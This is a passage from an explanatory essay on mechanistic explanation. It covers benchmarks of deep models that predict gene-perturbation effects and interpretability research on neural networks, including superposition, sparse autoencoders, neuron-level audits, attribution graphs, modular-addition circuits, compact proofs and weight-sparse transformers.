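Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used three data sets from two cell lines to test how well models predict the effects of changing a single gene that was not changed in any training experiment. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a rule that always predicts the average result of the training experiments. The most successful method was a linear model that used results from changing genes in the other cell line. Prior training on undisturbed cells helped only a little. This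 makes sense if the problem is causal, since data on such cells show which genes are active together but not which genes affect which others.

### The dispute over measures

Defenders of the deep models soon answered that the tests were at fault. Almost any change to a gene may set off some of the same reactions in a cell, such as a response to stress. To see the effect on scoring, divide the response to changing gene *t* into a part *m* that all the changes share and a part $s_t$ that is specific to that gene. If the two parts are unrelated, a prediction of *m* alone has a correlation with the true response of

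$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert s_t\rVert^2}}$$

where ‖*m*‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the shared part. If that sum is four times as large as for the specific part, the correlation is about 0.89. A rule that ignores which gene the experimenter changed would then look excellent, and a model that had learned something about the specific part could improve the score only slightly.

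*Systema* found that such averages did about as well as three published models on ten data sets, and proposed measures that focus on what is specific to each gene. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues tested whether each of 13 measures could distinguish predictions known to be good from predictions known to be uninformative. Several common measures often failed to. On the measures that could distinguish them, deep models beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes even the additive rule.

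Newer benchmarks partly support both sides. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), the choice of measure reverses which cases look easy. Predicted and observed gene activity agreed best when changing a gene did very little, because the cells then resembled normal ones. When Li and colleagues scored only the changes in activity, the models did better on genes with large effects. PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes responded, but no method predicted responses reliably in a new type of cell.

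*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, helps to explain the conflicting results. Across nine data sets, simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the cases and did poorly on about 30%. Deep models did better than the simple rules on the cases where those rules did poorly, but averaging over all the cases hides this advantage. In those difficult cases, the deep models could predict which genes would respond and in which direction, but not by how much.

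Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the score of the average response from every other score. In one cell line, a fairly simple statistical method beat the average response by only 2.3 percentage points at predicting the direction of the 100 largest changes, and in a second it had no advantage. They also point out that shuffling the predictions among the genes leaves some popular measures unchanged, so a model could score well on them while being wrong about every gene. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear model beat all the deep models tested on a widely used data set.

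The largest public test is an annual contest run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the entries did not consistently beat naive baselines across all measures, and the winners combined deep learning with classical statistics. The organisers made the 2026 task harder. According to the institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the models had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines without data from any such experiment in those cells.

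A laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina won Arc's virtual cell competition in November 2026, and Illumina (2026) attributes the win to a very large collection of cell data. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all drew on real experiments. That fits the earlier finding that data from interventions help most, although the ranking doesn't show by how much any team beat a simple rule.

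The deep models have therefore learned something real about the effects of changing genes, but this shows mainly where simple rules fail, and it is not yet reliable enough to replace the experiments. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and advises researchers to choose measures that suit the intended use.

### From a prediction to a reason

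Even a much better score might not be enough if the model is meant to explain. Suppose a model correctly predicts that turning down gene X will reduce the activity of gene Z. That might be all a drug company needs, but a biologist who wants the mechanism also needs to know whether X acts on Z directly or through another gene, and a list of predicted activities does not include that.

There is already some evidence that models designed to predict how a cell responds to a genetic change can be poor at identifying the change from the response. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which a model is given a cell's response and has to identify which gene the experimenter changed. GEARS, scGPT and another model designed to predict effects did little better than chance.

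A sufficiently good predictor could still help biologists find the mechanism by letting them simulate experiments. For example, they could turn off X while forcing Y to stay on, which would distinguish a simple chain (X to Y to Z) from the feed-forward loop with the "and" rule. Suppose Z's normal activity is 5 and turning off X alone reduces it to 2. With Y forced on, Z returns to 5 in the chain but stays at 2 in the loop.

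The additive rule can't distinguish these mechanisms. Forcing Y on changes nothing in a normal cell, where Y is already on, so the rule predicts 2 + 5 − 5 = 2 in both cases. To distinguish them, a model has to predict how the two changes interact, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found the deep models weakest at this. Li and colleagues likewise report that foundation models, which are first trained on large general collections of cells, underestimate how strongly some pairs of genes reinforce each other. A biologist therefore still has to do the experiment to find out whether X acts through Y.

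## Neural networks as mechanisms to be explained

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, repeat any calculation exactly, and test in seconds whether one unit acts through another. No biologist knows a cell this well. Yet researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, say in *decomposing language models into understandable components* that they understand a trained network's mathematics exactly but not why it results in the behaviour they see.

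Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1. It computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

Anyone can calculate *y* for all four combinations of inputs, but a mechanistic explanation also identifies what each unit contributes to the result. The first unit counts the inputs that are on, the second detects when both are on, and the last step uses the second unit's output to cancel the first's, so the output is 1 only when exactly one input is on. Someone who knows this can see immediately that disabling the second unit would make the network output the number of inputs that are on.

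A reader can spot these jobs in three short formulas, but not in billions of weights. The weights specify every connection, but they don't show which units work together, what each group contributes to a particular behaviour, or which connections that behaviour depends on. Researchers have to work this out, much as they would have to find the arithmetic unit in a list of the 6502 chip's transistors.

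Size is also a more direct obstacle to explaining a neural network than it is in López-Rubio and Ratti's argument about cancer, because the network's weights are parts of the thing to be explained.

### Methods borrowed from biology

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex networks as they would study organisms. They contrast this approach, mechanistic interpretability, with tools that explain one decision at a time, for instance by highlighting the parts of a picture that most affected its classification.

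CLIP is a neural network that learned to match images with text. If somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the part of the image CLIP relied on doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains this mistake and lets them predict similar ones.

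*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes three strategies that biologists use. Decomposition divides a behaviour into simpler tasks, localisation finds the parts that carry out each task, and recomposition puts the parts back together in a working model. Rabiza, like Kästner and Crook, illustrates these strategies with InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues analysed over several years.

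Olah's team generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible, then sorted the units of the first five layers into families by what they responded to. One family responded to curves. The team traced its connections back towards the input and found that detectors of simple striped patterns feed rough line detectors. The rough line detectors feed line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the curve detectors. To check whether the curve detectors were responding only to particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial images and found that they responded to a curve whatever its colour or fill.

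The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does, and a version one researcher built by hand behaved much like the original. Kästner and Crook use this to answer the worry that large networks are hopelessly complicated. Many parameters repeat the same pattern, so nobody has to inspect them one by one.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel is more doubtful. She thinks a map of the components is of little use when they are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza replies that researchers can use larger components, such as circuits. That works for curves, but they are a favourable case because people already have the concept of a curve and can check whether a picture contains one. The rest of the network may not have parts that are as easy to name.

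A strict mechanist might also deny that a network is a mechanism. Computers usually run networks as operations on large tables of numbers, so no piece of hardware corresponds to a particular unit. Rabiza answers that the same calculation can run on many kinds of hardware, and that its description is a mechanism sketch that deliberately omits the physical details. This seems reasonable if one accepts that the feed-forward loop explains a delay in both a cell and an electrical circuit. Rabiza makes an exception for cases where the hardware affects the result, as when a self-driving car recognises an obstacle too late because its processor is slow.

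### What counts as a mechanistic account of a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions on its explanations:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself, not the larger software system that uses it, which might include a search tool or several networks.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
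- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show that it is wrong.

They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to fit a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is close to Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, with the advantage that researchers can check every step.

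Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that a person could understand an explanation, or that it would pass Ratti and López-Rubio's usability test. Because an explanation can be "ontic" without being intelligible, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that let networks succeed on new cases. They consider the field's project intractable without it.

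Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* against assuming that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists describe the same body in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and no level is the only mechanistic one. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best division may depend on the purpose. They also object to treating the study of behaviour as a rival to the study of mechanisms, because behaviour can help identify the mechanism. An unusual pattern of errors, for example, can rule out some algorithms before anyone looks inside the network.

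Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they think the best explanation depends on the user's concepts and goals. But they also argue that each network contains a single ideal explanation for researchers to extract. The two positions are compatible if the network determines which descriptions are accurate and the user chooses among those. Pluralism is still limited, because researchers need evidence that the parts they identify are better than arbitrary pieces. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons supported some causal claims but explained hardly anything.

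### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious candidates for parts are the individual units, called neurons, but some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Because of such neurons, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

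The leading explanation was superposition, a way for a network to represent more properties than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three properties, A, B and C, if each property has its own combination of activities:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

These are three directions, 120° apart, on a graph with one neuron's activity on each axis. To detect A, a later unit multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in A and adds the results. If only A is present, the total is 1 for A and −1/2 for both B and C, so if later units ignore negative totals, only the unit for A responds. If A and B are present together, the total for each is only 1/2. This works as long as the properties rarely occur together, but it makes the neurons hard to interpret, since the first one changes its activity for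 all three.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. It approximates the original network's activity *x* as a sum of learned features:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, *b* is a constant, and *F* is the number of features. Training reduces the difference between *x* and its approximation but penalises feature activity, which leaves most features at zero. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of papers, a small set of active features from a large pool accounts for the activity at each token (a word or part of a word).

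In 2023, Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some were for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Rabiza reports that an evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model in commercial use.

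Researchers choose *F*, the number of features, before training, and their choice affects what they find. An autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, had one feature for San Francisco. An autoencoder with four million had two in its place, and one with 34 million had eleven. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between such results.

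The differences between smaller and larger autoencoders would be harmless if the larger ones only divided the same things more finely. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some nearly matched features already there, but others supplied information that the smaller autoencoders had missed entirely, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

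Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the directions of the features, and it broke many of them down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, combined features for scientists, Germany and famous people. So the features in a large autoencoder aren't basic units either. Researchers chose the figure of 34 million as a setting, and it isn't a count of the parts of Claude 3 Sonnet.

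An autoencoder's copy of the activity is also imperfect. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that substituting the copy at a single layer typically made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have improved since then, but any explanation in terms of their features still omits whatever they fail to copy.

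Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method relies on the theory that a network represents properties as directions and uses few of them at a time. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives evidence against the first part of this theory. Hewitt found a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. If a direction always stood for one property, applying it more strongly should only increase that property's effect. However, Hewitt searched for this direction deliberately, so the directions that a network normally uses may still stand for one property each.

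### The case for neurons

Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata reinterprets the evidence from InceptionV1, including a circuit that Cammarata and Olah had presented as an example of superposition. The network seemed to store information about cars across unrelated dog neurons for later use, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

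Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames much of the confusion on InceptionV1's design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them were after changes to the design, with the same training data and number of parameters.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and called each a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

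These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one auditor might count as a single theme and another as three. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises readers to treat the figure as a rough guide. Feature counts are therefore still arbitrary, because although the network fixes the number of neurons, the user has to decide how many jobs each one does, much as an autoencoder's user has to choose the number of parts.

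A mechanist would look at what a neuron does to the rest of the network as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that, in most language models, a neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to a running total that later layers take as input. Its activity can change the size and sign of this contribution but not its direction.

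*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, whose author is John, so it looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs.

Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still pass this test if it did unrelated jobs on different occasions. When they moved a neuron's output from one layer to another, it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many of them, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

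Autoencoders were also supposed to be better than neurons at describing a model's activity in terms of a few active parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons do this just as well. If so, the main remaining argument for autoencoders is that their features may be easier to name, and the new results on neurons weaken that too. But most of this evidence comes from openly available models. The pseudonymous commentator testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

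### Tracing connections

A list of well-understood neurons or features would not show how they causally affect one another. The basic way to find out is to change one internal activity and measure the effects downstream. Researchers can set the activity to zero, or replace it with the value it had when the network processed a different text. Suppose a model continues a sentence about Paris with "France". If replacing one component's activity with its value from a similar sentence about Rome changes the answer to "Italy", the component probably carries information about which city or country the sentence concerns.

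Ayonrinde and Jaburi use such changes in their three criteria for when a pattern of activity represents a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Third, inserting the pattern when the property is absent must make the network more likely to act as if the property were present. The first two criteria resemble the two halves of Craver's mutual manipulability test, and the third requires that the network can misrepresent its input.

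Testing every component separately takes too long in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects. If a component's activity changes from *a* to *a*′, the output *y* should change by about

$$\Delta y\approx (a'-a)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the components. The estimate can fail badly near a threshold. If *y* = max(0, *a* − 1) and *a* rises from 0.5 to 2, *y* rises by 1, but the estimate is zero because the derivative at 0.5 is zero. Researchers therefore use the estimates to find promising connections and then check those with real interventions. Arora and colleagues use a method based on such derivatives to trace circuits of neurons.

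### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published attribution graphs for another of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which learned features affected which others while the model processed one text. To draw the graphs, they trained a set of 30 million features to replace the model's neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to any later one, which shortens the chains of influence.

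Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step between the two cities. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that prompt the model to name a capital. Both groups then activated features for saying "Austin". A weaker, direct connection also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a memorised association between the cities as well.

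The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. These results are what two separate routes meeting at the answer would produce, rather than a single chain from one group to the next. The next step, exchanging Texas for another state, belongs with tests that alter a network to check an explanation.

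This is recognisably a mechanistic explanation, with components, activities and connections supported by interventions. A reader can use it to work out what would happen if one part failed. But each part in the final diagram is a group of features that the researchers put together by hand because their meanings seemed related, and somebody else might have grouped them differently.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes. Even those accounts are partial, because the graphs don't explain attention, the process that determines which earlier words the model draws information from, but take its results as given. The graphs also include error terms for activity that the features don't capture, and the researchers pruned many small influences to make the graphs readable. Each graph covers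 a single text, so the Dallas graph doesn't establish that the model answers every question about capitals this way. Understanding a graph could take several hours, even for a text of only tens of words.

### Labels written by other models

Naming 30 million features by hand, at five seconds each, would take nearly five years without a break, so researchers have language models write the labels. Usually, one model is given passages that strongly activate a neuron or feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, given only this description, predicts the neuron or feature's activity on new text. The label's score depends on how well the predictions match the actual activity.

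Cammarata says that a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have since used AI agents that run their own experiments on a neuron before describing it. For neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge using only these descriptions could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

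Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. Among the passages it picks out, the share that really activate the neuron is

$$\frac{0.001\times0.95}{0.001\times0.95+0.999\times0.05}\approx 2\%$$

A label such as "text about ships" might distinguish the passages that activate a neuron from random ones even if the neuron responds only to shipwrecks. A harder test would include passages about ships that haven't been wrecked.

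Tigges and colleagues also used a test closer to what a mechanist would want. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then supplied activity that another model had simulated from the neuron's description. When the neuron would have been strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Both results suggest that the descriptions contain information about when the neurons are active.

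A label can describe when a neuron is active but leave out the effect of that activity. The automatic description of the "John" neuron, for example, covered only when it was active and didn't mention John.

### Whether larger networks are harder to explain

The newest evidence supports different conclusions about single parts and whole networks. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while in a larger version several neurons each respond to some of those kinds. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters.

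The number of parts at work is another matter. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token with only a 2.9% increase in the model's prediction error. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and their figure leaves out one subnetwork that is always on. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models of different sizes. In four families of ordinary models, without experts, the results were as follows:

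| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows faster than the share falls, so the number needed for each token rises. In every model family, it rises more slowly than the number of parameters. A hundredfold increase in Gemma 3's parameters means about twenty times as many neurons to account for.

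No one could follow even 14,000 neurons one by one, so the growth to 286,000 matters less than whether the neurons form groups. These are also the numbers of neurons needed to keep nearly all of a model's predictions intact, and explaining one answer may take far fewer. The Dallas diagram needed only a handful of groups. A more direct test of the effect of size would trace the same behaviour through small and large models and compare how many groups each explanation needs and how much it leaves out.

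Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular case.

One of Lindsey's reasons concerns what models can do, whatever their size. Researchers can often learn something about how a language model reached an answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out first. Claude Mythos 5.2, from late 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers depend more on what they can find inside the model.

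## Rebuilding and altering neural networks to test an explanation

Researchers who rely on what they find inside a model need a way to check it. Neural networks are convenient for this because a researcher can write a new network from an explanation, or remove everything the explanation leaves out, and see whether the behaviour remains.

### Hand-written curve detectors

An early test used the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah's team analyzed. According to *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the network builds its curve detectors out of line detectors. Olah wrote a short program that set a new network's weights from this account, without copying them from the original. The team then showed both networks artificial curves with many radii and orientations, and the hand-written detectors responded much as the trained ones did.

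So the account contains enough information to build a curve detector. The copy handled changes in colour and texture less well than the original did, which suggests that the account leaves out whatever the original uses to handle them.

Olah's team also altered InceptionV1 by removing a detector for animal heads facing right. The network then began to misclassify animals that faced right. A general loss of accuracy would have been much weaker evidence, since removing almost any heavily used part might cause one.

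### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered a complete algorithm from a small network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The algorithm is easier to follow with 12 numbers than with 113, because then it works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Place each number on a circle at 30° per hour, and store it as the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300°, so the network stores (0.5, −0.87). The number 3 is at 90°, which gives (0, 1). To add the angles, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

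$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B,\qquad \sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B$$

For 10 and 3 these give 0.87 and 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score equal to the cosine of the angle between *c* and that point. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and the opposite number, 7, scores −1. The margin over the neighbours is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be tiny.

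Adding a second circle, with steps of 150° instead of 30°, widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones. The correct answer again scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87, so their totals over the two circles are zero. The best wrong answers total 1, against 2 for the correct one. The trained network used five circles with different step sizes, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies.

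To test this account, they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines. The network's error rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, apparently because the rest was noise. When they instead kept only the neuron activity that should have been irrelevant according to the account, the network did worse than random guessing.

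The account also explained a feature of training that had puzzled researchers. The network learned its training pairs quickly but got most new pairs wrong until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the addition circuit had been forming since about the 1,400th pass. The late jump came when training removed what the network had memorised. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds a theory of how the circles emerge from random starting weights in a two-layer network.

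A very similar network can add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same task with 59 numbers. The clock method requires the network to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that it couldn't multiply the inputs. Those networks still placed the numbers on circles, but then averaged the points for the two numbers being added.

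On the 12-hour circle, the average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the right answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza method, because the averages fall inside the circle, in slices. Its weakness is that opposite numbers, such as 3 and 9, average to the centre, which has no direction.

The weakness distinguishes the two methods. The clock method scores the answer 1 equally strongly for 10 + 3 and 7 + 6. The pizza method scores it 0.97 for 7 + 6, because 7 and 6 are neighbours on the circle, but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in a network with fixed attention. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%, so anyone who had inferred the clock method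 from the circles alone would have been wrong.

Both accounts still had a hole in them. Earlier researchers had checked that the neurons double the angle by trying every input, but they couldn't say how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked it out for the pizza networks. Let θ be the angle of the correct sum and γ the angle of a possible answer. Then

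$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\big(0,\cos(\tfrac{\theta}{2}+\varphi)\big)\,\cos(\gamma+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta-\gamma)$$

The right-hand side is the clock score, apart from the factor of 2/3. The left-hand side is the area under a curve, and each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of that area at its own value of φ. The weights fit this well, since a neuron's output is shifted by almost exactly twice as much as its input. The formula also let Yip and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the rectangles' total area and the true area without running the network on every pair.

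### Proofs from explanations

That last step is an example of a more general test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024), a team led by the computer scientist Jason Gross uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network is accurate. A better explanation should let the proof take less work.

Researchers trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The explanation is that the network pays more attention to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 58 and 60, the 60 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as the 58.

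Running such a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves how accurate it is without any explanation. A proof that uses the explanation skips most of them. For instance, if the order of the four numbers hardly matters, the proof doesn't need to check every order. But it has to assume the worst case for anything it doesn't check.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
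| Nothing: run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's three separate paths, and the irrelevance of order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, that attention rises steadily with the size of a number | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also, a one-pattern approximation of the attention | about 2 million | 31.6% |

A wrong explanation would make the guarantee weak but not false, because the computation gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any network of this design. All these networks are about 99.9% accurate, so the shortfall in the lower rows shows how much the proofs' worst-case assumptions reduce the limit. Gross and colleagues found that the limit was higher for networks that the one-pattern approximation fitted better. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using such proofs to grade any causal explanation of a network, since accuracy and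 simplicity both improve the grade.

The method has trouble with noise. Each part of the network departs slightly from the explanation, and in practice these departures mostly cancel out. Unless someone can explain why they cancel, the proof has to cover the worst case, in which they add up. Gross and colleagues found that this could make the limit useless even in a one-layer network, and they suspect that often no short explanation of the cancellation exists. This is a serious problem for applying the method to large language models.

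### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models, typically with eight layers, on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

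Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it. The researchers froze every other part at its average activity, so those parts could no longer carry information about the particular text. The remaining circuit had to give the correct ending a probability of roughly 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead froze only the circuit, performance was badly damaged.

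One task was to close quoted text with the right mark. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the two ends have to match. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections and, unlike the Dallas graph, gives a complete account of the task. Early in the model, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

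The circuit for closing nested lists led to a better test, because it predicted mistakes. The model has to write two closing brackets at the end of a list inside another list, but only one at the end of a flat list. It determines the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and comparing the average with a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistakenly write only one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake on long lists. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting a comment with unmatched brackets in front. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose internals nobody had examined, made the long-list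 mistake too.

This is very close to what Ratti and López-Rubio ask of a mechanistic model. A person used it to work out what an untried change would do, and the prediction was correct.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand, so their successes are a favourable selection. Even the parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only nine of them, so explaining the task does not explain everything those parts do.

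A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a given size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

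In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applied a stricter standard to one of these models and found that many of its nonzero weights can be explained individually. The same was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters.

Tests on much larger models have been less complete. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Their simplified account of a few attention heads worked when the answers had the usual labels, A to D, but explained only part of what the heads did when the labels were random letters.

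### Steering

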